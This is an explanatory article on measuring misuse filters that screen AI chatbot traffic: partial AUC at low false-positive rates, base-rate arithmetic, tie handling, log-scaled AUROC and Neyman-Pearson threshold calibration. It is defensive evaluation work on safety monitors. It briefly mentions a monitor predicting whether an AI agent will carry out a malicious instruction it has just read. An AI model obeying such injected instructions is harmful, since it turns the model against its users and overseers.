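# Partial AUC at low false-positive rates and interpretable linear scores for AI misuse filters

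## What a misuse filter does and why false alarms dominate

A misuse filter is a program that checks exchanges between people and an AI system and flags those that look like attempts to cause serious harm, such as writing malware or developing a biological weapon. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run these filters alongside the model because models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes answer them. The filter typically gives each exchange a score and flags it if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

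Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a filter that wrongly flags even one in a hundred harmless exchanges will flag far more honest users than dangerous ones. Partial AUC accounts for this by measuring accuracy only at settings where the filter flags very few harmless exchanges. An interpretable linear score, one of the simplest scores a filter can use, adds up stated features of an exchange, each multiplied by a weight, so that a person can see why the exchange scored high. The case for such scores comes largely from medicine and lending, and whether it applies to misuse filters is an open question.

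### What the filter reads and what follows a flag

The narrowest filters read only the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to identify because requests for defensive security work, which are common and valuable, look very much like them, and ordinary coding questions look somewhat like both.

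Other filters read the response, or the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. It scores the request first, then scores the response in small batches as the model writes it. The classifier keeps the request in view throughout, since some answers look harmless until they are read with the question. Filters can also check a good deal of material that the user never typed. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover web search results, files, stored memory and content from connected services, and any of these can trigger a block.

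The strictest response to a flagged request is to refuse it, and a milder one is to pass it to a weaker model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A classifier that uses little computation can also escalate a flagged exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier, which makes the decision. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first classifier can then flag more traffic, because a false alarm uses some extra computation but the user usually notices nothing.

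Finally, the company can log the exchange and review it later. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required that all traffic on its most capable models be kept for 30 days, to help find attacks spread over many requests and its own false alarms. Companies combine these measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals by the model, classifiers around it, offline detection, and a stricter boundary for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

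### Who bears a false alarm

False alarms first affect people with legitimate questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes some of these users, including people trying to interpret lab results or understand symptoms, biology students, and healthcare professionals. An update in August cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a cybersecurity classifier added in late June also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

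Independent testers ran into the same blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. A false alarm can also cost the user money, because as of September 2026 Anthropic bills for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. These requests are in the categories where Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest.

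False alarms also hurt the provider, though less directly. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

Anthropic accepted many of these false alarms on purpose. It sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, a band it calls a "safety margin", because a single missed case in biology or cybersecurity could be catastrophic. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, the technical report that accompanied the model, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not *intended* to block. By that definition, an honest virologist's question is not a false positive if it falls in a deliberately blocked area. The definition can also affect the reported numbers. Anthropic's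 *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to a policy change that lets users look for software vulnerabilities with the model. Below, a false positive means any benign exchange that the filter flags, whatever its designers intended.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Suppose a team tests a filter on 100 exchanges that experts have labelled harmful and 1,000 that they have labelled benign. The filter gives each exchange a score between 0 and 1. The team then counts how many of each kind score at or above five different levels. (The numbers are invented.)

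| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 100) | Benign flagged (of 1,000) | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 1 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 10 | 80% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 98 | 400 | 98% | 40% |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The threshold is the score at or above which the filter flags an exchange. The true-positive rate (TPR), also known as sensitivity or recall, is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign exchanges that it flags. Specificity is one minus the FPR, so the filter's FPR of 1% at a threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a specificity of 99%. Each threshold produces one pair of FPR and TPR, called its operating point. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate, so a team that wants to catch more misuse with the same score has to accept more false alarms.

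The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the filter flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A filter that guessed at random would follow the diagonal between those corners.

The area under the whole curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.96, which is high.

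### Linear scores and linear probes

A linear score is a weighted sum of features plus a constant: *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*. The features can be named, meaning that a person can state and check them. In another invented example, a score starts at −2, adds 3 if the request asks for working attack code, adds 2 if it names someone else's computer system, and subtracts 2 if it gives evidence of permission. A request with the first two features scores 3, and the same request with evidence of permission scores 1. Anyone can redo the sum and dispute an input or a weight.

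A linear probe computes the same sum over a language model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Cunningham and colleagues then convert the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with a function that preserves the ranking of scores. Probes take very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter begins by screening activations, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Although a probe is linear, it isn't easy to inspect, because an activation, unlike a named feature, isn't labeled with what it measures.

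### The arithmetic of rare events

The filter in the table catches 80% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 1%. If a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful, the filter would flag 80 of the harmful ones. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 100,000 exchanges, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

Suppose the team improves the filter until it has the same TPR at an FPR of 0.05%, twenty times lower. The false flags drop to about 5,000 a day against the same 80 true ones, and about 1.6% of flags are correct. The general formula, with *p* for the share of traffic that is harmful, is:

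share of flags that are correct = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Here, raising the TPR from 80% to 100% at an FPR of 0.05% would increase the share of correct flags only from 1.6% to 2.0%, while halving the FPR instead would increase it to 3.1%. For half of all flags to be correct at a TPR of 80%, the filter could raise only about one false flag per 125,000 benign exchanges.

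Published filters can score well and still fall far short of this. The research filter in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) correctly passes 98.6% to 98.9% of benign prompts on average over seven test sets, depending on the underlying language model. That is an FPR of 1.1% to 1.4%, or 110,000 to 140,000 false flags a day in the example. The number of false alarms also depends heavily on what users ask. The filter made no mistakes on sets of coding prompts and school mathematics problems, but it flagged 2.9% to 6.1% of Alpaca, another of the benign sets.

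*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the thing tested for is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

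Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with 100,000 loggable events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Several detectors with published results had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than Axelsson's target, though a few came close to it. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise intrusions does. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson advised leaving out any rule with even a remote chance of firing on benign activity, which is also relevant to choosing features for a score.

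Misuse filters raise a similar but not identical problem. Axelsson was worried that a security officer who has to investigate every alarm would soon learn to ignore them. That applies directly when a company logs flags for people to review, and 5,000 false flags a day would require many reviewers. When the filter refuses automatically, nobody has to read the flags, and it matters more how often the filter refuses honest users. Someone who sends 50 harmless requests a day would get a false refusal about every other day at an FPR of 1%, and about once in 40 days at 0.05%. These figures assume that false alarms are spread evenly across users, but Fable 5's biology and security users get more of them.

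The calculation also depends on the assumed rarity of misuse, and 100 in 10 million is only an illustration. Axelsson likewise called the probabilities in the intrusion example subjective. If 10,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, about 62% of flags would be correct at an FPR of 0.05%, but only about 7% at an FPR of 1%. A filter with an FPR of several per cent would flag mostly harmful exchanges only if misuse were very common.

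Most of the ROC curve therefore describes thresholds that nobody could deploy. At launch, Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, even though they were deliberately broad and mostly sent people to another model instead of turning them away. A filter that refuses outright has to trigger much less often. Yet in the invented table, about 96% of the area under the curve comes from FPRs above 5%, and only 0.6% comes from FPRs below 1%.

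The AUC can thus be higher for the filter that performs worse at a usable FPR. For example, a second filter might catch 30% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 1%, 95% at 5%, 99% at 10% and all of them at 40%. Its AUC would be about 0.97, slightly above the first filter's 0.96, but at an FPR of 1% it would miss 70 of every 100 harmful exchanges, while the first filter would miss 20. Partial AUC, which measures the area under the curve only across the usable low FPRs, would be higher for the first filter.

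A linear score, which is a sum of named features, can be simple enough for a person to inspect, but it may not catch enough misuse at false-positive rates of a fraction of one per cent. It might separate most harmful exchanges from most benign ones and still score the few benign exchanges that look most harmful too high, and those few set the false-positive rate.

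## Choosing the false-positive range and computing the partial area

Partial AUC measures how well the harmful exchanges outscore those few benign ones. For a chosen limit *a* on the FPR, it is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of zero up to *a*:

pAUC(*a*) = ∫₀ᵃ TPR(*u*) d*u*

Here TPR(*u*) is the TPR at an FPR of *u*. A perfect filter has a TPR of 1 at every FPR, so its partial AUC is *a*. A filter that scores at random has a TPR equal to its FPR, so its partial AUC is the area of a triangle, *a*²/2.

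### Origins in medical testing

*Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve* (McClish, 1989) proposed measuring this area over a range of FPRs chosen in advance. Using a range instead of a single point can change the conclusion. The paper's example compares readings of CT head scans made with and without the patient's clinical history. According to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, the two sets of readings differed significantly at an FPR of exactly 10%, but their areas from 0 to 10% did not.

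*A Receiver Operating Characteristic Partial Area Index for Highly Sensitive Diagnostic Tests* (Jiang et al., 1996) instead measures the area only where the TPR is high, with mammography as its example. A filter that refuses requests outright needs McClish's version, because too many false alarms would make it unusable. Jiang's version may suit the first classifier in a cascade better, because later classifiers can't catch a harmful exchange that the first one doesn't pass on.

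Dodd and Pepe (2003), in *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression*, showed that the partial AUC is also a probability. It is the chance that, for one harmful and one benign item picked at random, the benign item is among the top-scoring fraction *a* of benign items and the harmful item still outscores it. Anyone can therefore estimate it by counting the pairs that meet both conditions, without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

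McClish's method assumed that scores follow normal distributions, and Dodd and Pepe tested what happens when they don't. In their simulation, 30% of ill patients scored far above healthy ones and the other 70% scored just like them. One method that assumed a normal-type curve underestimated the partial area by 18% for a false-positive limit of 5%, and by 40% for a limit of 20%, even when fitted only to the range of interest. Counting pairs gave very little bias, though its estimates vary somewhat more from sample to sample. Misuse scores could easily follow a similar pattern, since some requests are blatant and others are close to ordinary work, so counting pairs seems safer for filters.

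### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 20 benign items, and the two highest-scoring ones score 0.9 and 0.7. Five harmful items score 0.95, 0.85, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. With a limit of *a* = 0.10, only the top two benign items count, since two is 10% of 20.

One harmful item outscores the benign item at 0.9, and three outscore the one at 0.7, so four of the ten pairs that count are correctly ordered. The whole test set has 5 × 20 = 100 pairs, so the partial AUC is 4/100, or 0.04. On the ROC curve, the TPR is 20% for FPRs from 0 to 5% and 60% from 5% to 10%, so the area is also 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.04.

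The other 18 benign items don't affect the partial AUC as long as they score below 0.7. If they all score below 0.3, the full AUC is 0.94. If they all score between 0.6 and 0.7, the full AUC is 0.58. The partial AUC is 0.04 in both cases.

A value of 0.04 is hard to interpret without knowing that the maximum is 0.10, so researchers usually rescale it. Dividing by *a* gives 0.4, which is the mean TPR over the range and also the share of the ten pairs in the right order. Narasimhan and Agarwal (2016), in *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve*, define partial AUC this way. McClish's standardisation instead sets chance at 0.5 and perfect detection at 1, to match the full AUC:

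standardised pAUC = ½ × [1 + (pAUC − *a*²/2) / (*a* − *a*²/2)]

In the example this is ½ × [1 + (0.04 − 0.005) / (0.10 − 0.005)], or 0.684.

| Scaling | Example | Chance | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw area | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Mean TPR | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 |
| McClish standardised | 0.684 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three go by the name "partial AUC", and a report that omits the scaling leaves the reader unable to compare its figures with anyone else's. A partial AUC of 0.68 up to an FPR of 10% could mean that the filter catches 68% of harmful items on average over that range. If the figure is standardised, the filter catches only about 39%. The software doesn't settle the matter, because *pROC*, an open-source package for analysing ROC curves, makes McClish's formula optional. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, state both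 their limit (10%) and their scaling (McClish's), which is enough to convert the number:

mean TPR = *a*/2 + (1 − *a*/2) × (2 × standardised pAUC − 1)

Standardising also makes filters look more alike. At small false-positive limits, a gain of ten percentage points in mean TPR raises the standardised value by only about 0.05.

### How the full AUC can favour the worse filter

The reversal in the earlier pair of filters can also arise when a signal's benign scores spread widely. For example, a filter could use either of two signals, A or B, as its score. Both give benign exchanges normally distributed scores with a mean of 0. Under signal A, harmful exchanges have a mean score of 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. Under signal B, harmful exchanges have a mean score of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but benign exchanges have a standard deviation of 1.5.

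For normal scores like these, with Φ as the standard normal distribution function, μ as the harmful mean, and σₕ and σ_b as the harmful and benign standard deviations:

AUC = Φ(μ / √(σₕ² + σ_b²))

TPR(*u*) = Φ((μ + σ_b Φ⁻¹(*u*)) / σₕ)

The AUC is 0.921 for A and 0.927 for B, so B looks slightly better. The second formula gives the TPR at particular FPRs:

| FPR | TPR, signal A | TPR, signal B |
|---|---|---|
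| 0.1% | 13.8% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 37.2% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 63.9% | 36.9% |
| 10% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| 20% | 87.7% | 98.1% |

At an FPR of 1%, B catches slightly fewer harmful requests than guessing, which would catch 1%. Its benign scores spread so widely that 1% of them exceed 3.49, more than two standard deviations above the average harmful score. B makes up for this at FPRs above about 10%, which are too high for any filter that refuses requests. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, who developed a way to compare partial areas without assuming normal scores, likewise point out that comparing whole areas is insensitive when two ROC curves cross.

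Partial AUC ranks the signals correctly. Up to an FPR of 10%, the mean TPR is 0.59 for A and 0.36 for B, and A's mean is higher for any FPR limit up to about 40%.

Real filters show the same pattern to a lesser degree. In one of Alfano and colleagues' tests, on single cybersecurity requests, the classifier with the highest AUC had a slightly lower partial AUC than three language models did. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports wider gaps between AUC and the detection rate at thresholds set for 5% false alarms. One monitor, which combined a model's activations with the visible text to spot high-stakes requests, had an AUC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them. Another, which predicted whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction it had just read, had an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases.

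Some of that second gap comes from how Gao counted. The AUC treats each attempt separately, while the false-alarm budget applies to a case of ten attempts, so one alarm on a harmless attempt uses up the budget for the whole case. Gao also set thresholds cautiously and labelled this test as having too few positive cases. The result is a good reason not to rely on AUC, but it doesn't show how steeply a typical filter's ROC curve drops at low FPRs.

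### Ties and interpolation

So far, no two items have had the same score. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* explains that ties produce diagonal segments on the ROC curve instead of steps. For the full AUC, the area under those diagonals matches a pair count in which each tied pair counts as half.

For partial AUC this agreement can fail, which matters especially for simple linear scores. The invented score described earlier, with three yes-or-no features, can take only six values. Suppose 2% of benign exchanges and 60% of harmful ones get the top value. The filter then has operating points at an FPR of zero, where it flags nothing, and at 2%, but none in between.

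The score's mean TPR up to an FPR of 1% depends on how ties are handled. Joining the two operating points with a straight line gives 15%, counting each tied pair as half correct gives 30%, and counting only harmful items that score strictly higher gives zero. The provider would also get zero with an ordinary threshold. Reaching the straight line would require flagging tied exchanges at random, which is a poor fit for a score meant to give reasons. A cautious report would therefore compute the partial area using only the TPRs that actual thresholds achieve.

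Language models that give whole-number scores have the same problem. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, one model that Alfano and colleagues tested could flag up to 38 of 3,846 benign transcripts. It flagged 23, because the next lower threshold would have flagged more than 38.

When the limit falls between two benign items, *pROC* interpolates along the curve, while Narasimhan and Agarwal's formula rounds up to a whole item. In the 20-item example, a limit of 7.5% gives a mean TPR of 0.33 with interpolation and 0.40 with rounding. Rounding matters most in small test sets with tight limits. With 500 benign items, a limit of 0.1% is half an item, so rounding up to one item extends the range to 0.2%.

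### Other measures for low false-positive rates

The simplest alternative is the TPR at one fixed FPR, which McNeil and Hanley (1984) discussed for medical tests. From it, a provider can see directly how much misuse the filter will catch if it flags one honest exchange in a thousand. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of filters for malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, reports the TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% because most prompts in real traffic are benign.

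The TPR at a single FPR has the drawback of being noisy. In the 20-item example, if the benign item at 0.7 had scored 0.82 instead, the TPR at an FPR of 5% would fall from 60% to 40%, while the mean TPR over FPRs up to 10% would fall only from 40% to 30%. An average over a range depends less on any one benign item, and this advantage grows with the number of benign items in the range.

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, count only the area where the FPR is below a maximum and the TPR is above a minimum. They argue that the ordinary partial area includes performance at TPRs too low to be acceptable, and they show two crossing curves that it ranks in the wrong order. In their comparison, each curve's range starts at the FPR where that curve first reaches the minimum TPR, so the example doesn't carry over directly to an area that starts at an FPR of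 zero. But such an area also includes performance at TPRs that a provider might consider useless.

This measure makes sense when someone has set both a maximum FPR and a minimum TPR. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* (Chaibub Neto, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) cites the World Health Organization's minimum for community tuberculosis screening, a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 70%. It also notes that the two-way area is zero for any test whose curve misses the target region. That could often happen with misuse filters. If the target region is an FPR of at most 1% and a TPR of at least 50%, signals A and B both score zero, although A catches about 40 times as much misuse at an FPR of 1%.

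Some AI researchers have moved to a third measure, log-scaled AUROC. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used it to compare filters for requests about biological weapons. They plot the FPR on a logarithmic axis, from 0.1% to 10%, and take the area under that curve. Scaled so that a perfect filter scores 1, it is:

log-scaled AUROC = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ TPR(*u*) d*u*/*u*, from *u* = 0.001 to *u* = 0.1

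This measure is the average TPR over FPRs spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis. The ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10% each get half the weight, whereas an ordinary partial AUC up to 10% gives 90% of the weight to FPRs above 1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose the logarithmic version because they considered the full AUC unreliable at low FPRs and the TPR at a single FPR too noisy. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives the same two reasons. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) uses the measure only for its strongest classifiers and the full AUC elsewhere.

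A log-scaled AUROC is easy to misread next to a standardised partial AUC, because guessing scores about 0.02 on it instead of 0.5. Here is how the two signals do on each measure:

| Measure | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUC | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 37% | 1% |
| Mean TPR up to 10% FPR | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Standardised partial AUC up to 10% FPR | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Log-scaled AUROC, 0.1% to 10% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
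| Two-way partial AUC (FPR ≤ 1%, TPR ≥ 50%) | 0 | 0 |

The last alternative, weighted error, puts a price on each kind of mistake. With *p* again as the harmful share of traffic, the expected cost per exchange at a given threshold is:

cost = *p* × (cost of a miss) × (1 − TPR) + (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm) × FPR

For each filter, the provider picks the threshold with the lowest weighted error, then compares the filters at those thresholds. Gao gives a similar formula as an alternative to a fixed false-alarm budget. In principle, weighted error is the most complete measure because it accounts for how rare misuse is and how much each error matters.

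The difficulty is deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Signal A's best threshold has an FPR of about 1.6% and reduces the total harm from errors by 28% compared with having no filter. No threshold on signal B reduces it. If a miss is instead 100,000 times as bad, B becomes the better signal, and its best threshold flags about 17% of benign traffic. Few providers could say with confidence which ratio is right for a request about a pathogen, and Gao did not measure these harms either. A limit on the FPR is easier to agree on, though it still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

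### Choosing the limit

A provider can calculate the limit from the number of false flags it can accept. If reviewers at the earlier service, with 10 million exchanges a day, can handle 5,000 false flags a day, the limit is 0.05%. Dodd and Pepe say the range should depend on the costs of false positives and the benefits of true ones, and that setting it requires input from economists and health services specialists. For a misuse filter, that would mean input from people who know how a refusal affects users and what a miss could lead to.

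Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *FairPOT*, a paper on making risk scores fairer between groups, that FPR limits are hard to connect to real needs. They instead restrict the comparison to the top-scoring share of all items. If 3% of patients have a disease, for example, doctors might look at the 10% with the highest scores. In live traffic, where nearly everything is benign, this hardly differs from limiting the FPR, but it works badly on the balanced test sets that filter developers often use. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign items, the top 10% might contain no benign items. The *FairPOT* definition then gives a perfect score of 1, however many harmful items the filter ranks below that top 10%.

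The provider should set the limit before seeing any results. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that the outcome of a comparison can depend strongly on the range chosen. With signals A and B, someone who had already seen the curves could report the TPR at a 5% false-positive rate, where A leads by 27 percentage points, or at 10%, where B leads by one point. The provider has similar freedom in choosing the scaling, the treatment of ties and the set of benign test items, so it makes sense to write those choices down in advance too.

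### Is a limit of 10% too high?

Published comparisons often go up to an FPR of 10%, but a filter that refuses requests might have to run at 0.1%. Partial AUC is meant to exclude unusable thresholds, but for such a filter, 99% of the range up to 10% would be above the highest usable FPR. For signal A, less than 0.25% of the area comes from FPRs below 0.1%.

The choice of false-positive range can reverse a ranking. Suppose filter C catches no harmful exchanges at FPRs below 1% and 90% of them above that, while filter D catches 60% at every FPR. Averaged over FPRs from 0 to 10%, C's TPR is 0.81 and D's is 0.60, so C appears much better. But D still catches 60% at an FPR of 0.1%, where C catches nothing.

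Lowering the limit to 0.1% would address this, with C scoring zero and D scoring 0.60, but it would make sampling error a serious problem. A test set of 1,000 benign items would have only one item in the range, and even 100,000 would have only 100. Benign items are easy to collect from ordinary traffic, but someone has to check that the highest-scoring ones are benign.

A logarithmic scale keeps more of the data. Log-scaled AUROC gives C a score of 0.45 and D a score of 0.60, which is the right order. However, a few benign items determine most of the score, since each one counts roughly in proportion to one over its rank. In a test with 10,000 benign items, the 11th-highest counts about 95 times as much as the 1,000th. Log scaling can also still rank filters wrongly. A filter that caught nothing below a false-positive rate of 0.2% and 90% above it would score 0.76 and beat D, although it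 too would catch nothing at 0.1%. A logarithmic axis can't reach zero, so someone has to choose where it starts, and a range that starts at 0.1% doesn't measure how a filter performs at 0.05%.

Higher limits are partly defensible because test sets often contain benign items that are harder than ordinary traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues included harmless prompts that look harmful, and expected much higher FPRs on them than in typical use. An FPR of 1% on such a set might therefore correspond to a much lower rate after deployment. Nobody can know how much lower without running the filter on real traffic, so the rate should be measured there, and the difference only weakly supports keeping a limit of 10%.

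The remaining option is to report the TPR at the intended FPR alongside the partial AUC. This takes little extra computation and would reveal the problem with filter C. However, an estimate at a single point is noisier, and the two measures may rank the filters differently. If they do, the choice should be based on the TPR at the intended FPR, because the filter will run at that FPR in use, provided that the test set has enough benign items to estimate it. For a score built from a handful of yes-or-no features, this TPR also shows whether any threshold with an FPR of 0.1% catches any misuse.

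## Setting the threshold and counting the benign data needed

In a test set of 10,000 benign exchanges, only the ten highest-scoring ones count towards the partial AUC at an FPR limit of 0.1%. The threshold also depends on only a few of the highest scores, since a provider that wants to flag at most ten of the 10,000 has to set it just above the eleventh-highest score.

Another sample of the same size from the same traffic would have a different top ten. A threshold with a true FPR of 0.1% flags ten benign items per 10,000 on average, but it could easily flag as few as 4 or as many as 17 in any one sample.

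### How much a count of flags can show

A filter that flags none of *n* benign items could still have a true FPR above zero. A filter with an FPR of *u* passes all *n* items with probability (1 − *u*)ⁿ if the items are independent. This probability falls to 5% when *u* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on the FPR. If a filter flags none of 1,000 items, its FPR could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 false flags a day at the service with 10 million daily exchanges.

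In one test by Alfano and colleagues, three language models each flagged none of 3,217 benign coding sessions at the stricter of two settings. The upper end of the 95% interval for the false-positive rate was 0.12%, slightly above 3/*n* because a two-sided interval leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Alfano and colleagues also warn that their standard error of zero does not mean zero risk, because they estimated it by resampling the sessions, and resampling a set with no flags always gives zero.

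An FPR estimated from only a few flags is still very uncertain. Five flags in 10,000 benign items give an observed FPR of 0.05%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.016% to 0.117%, so the filter might be well within a limit of 0.1% or might exceed it. With 50 flags in 100,000 items, the interval narrows to about 0.037% to 0.066%.

The number of harmful items matters too, though fewer are needed because the TPR usually isn't close to zero. If a filter catches 60 of 100 harmful items, the 95% interval for its TPR is about 50% to 70%, and adding benign data won't narrow it.

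### Choosing a threshold that stays within the limit

The obvious method, picking the lowest threshold that flags no more than 0.1% of the calibration set (the benign items used to set the threshold), often gives a true FPR above 0.1%. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 benign items, and used this method to set a threshold on each one for an FPR limit of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR over several subsets of the data, did no better.

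Their alternative is a form of Neyman-Pearson classification, which aims to catch as many harmful items as possible while keeping the FPR under a fixed limit. No method can guarantee that the FPR stays under the limit, because any calibration set might be unrepresentative by chance. Tong and colleagues therefore choose the threshold so that the true FPR has at most a small chance, such as 5%, of exceeding the limit.

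The provider first trains the score without the calibration items, then sorts their scores and allows only *m* of them above the threshold. For an FPR limit of *a* and a calibration set of *n* items, *m* is the largest number for which:

Σ (from *j* = 0 to *m*) C(*n*, *j*) × *a*ʲ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ 0.05

The sum is the chance that *m* or fewer calibration items come from the top-scoring fraction *a* of all benign traffic. If more than *m* do, the threshold falls inside that top fraction and the true FPR is below the limit.

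The strictest choice is *m* = 0, where the filter flags only items that outscore the whole calibration set. The sum is then (1 − *a*)ⁿ, so the smallest usable calibration set is:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *a*)

This gives 299 benign items for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 5,990 for 0.05%. The following table compares the two methods at a limit of 0.1%, assuming independent items with no tied scores.

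| Calibration items | Plain method: items above threshold | Plain method: chance of exceeding 0.1% | Neyman-Pearson: items above threshold | Neyman-Pearson: average true FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 2 | 42% | 0 | 0.033% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 58% | 4 | 0.050% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 53% | 83 | 0.084% |

The minimum of 2,995 benign items is enough to keep to the limit, but the filter then catches much less misuse than it could, because its average FPR is only a third of what the provider was willing to accept. Signal A from the previous section catches 13.8% of harmful exchanges at an FPR of 0.1%, but only about 8% at 0.033%. With 100,000 calibration items, it would catch about 13%. A provider can therefore catch more misuse by collecting more benign data, without changing the score.

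A larger calibration set also helps the plain method, which still exceeds the limit about half the time, but by less. The true FPR has a 5% chance of being above 0.17% with 10,000 items and above 0.12% with 100,000. A provider with a very large calibration set might reasonably accept that risk.

### Weaker guarantees and stronger assumptions

Conformal calibration, a related method, needs only 999 items for a limit of 0.1%, because its guarantee is weaker: it keeps the FPR within the limit only on average over the calibration sets the provider might have drawn. With 10,000 items it allows nine above the threshold, and the true FPR exceeds 0.1% about 46% of the time. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) suggests the stricter kind of guarantee when a single violation has serious consequences and there is enough calibration data. That seems right for a misuse filter, since a provider may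 use one threshold for months, and a good average over other calibration sets is little help if that threshold's FPR is too high.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal calibration on phishing and spam filters with an FPR limit of 1%. With the threshold set on ordinary validation data, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4% of legitimate emails. Conformal calibration reduced this to 0.8%, while the TPR fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. In a separate test with a smaller model, the average FPR was 0.6% whatever the size of the calibration set, but the FPR's standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails to 0.2 with 1,000. The paper recommends using at least 1,000. A limit of 0.1% would need about 10,000 to have as many emails near the threshold as 1,000 gives at 1%.

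Tied scores were a bigger problem. GPT-4o, another language model, gave only ten distinct scores, so the calibrated filter had an FPR of 0.1%, far below the limit, and caught only 56% of the bad emails. Averaging three randomised runs produced 105 distinct scores and raised the TPR to 73%. More benign data wouldn't fix ties in a linear score with only a few yes-or-no features.

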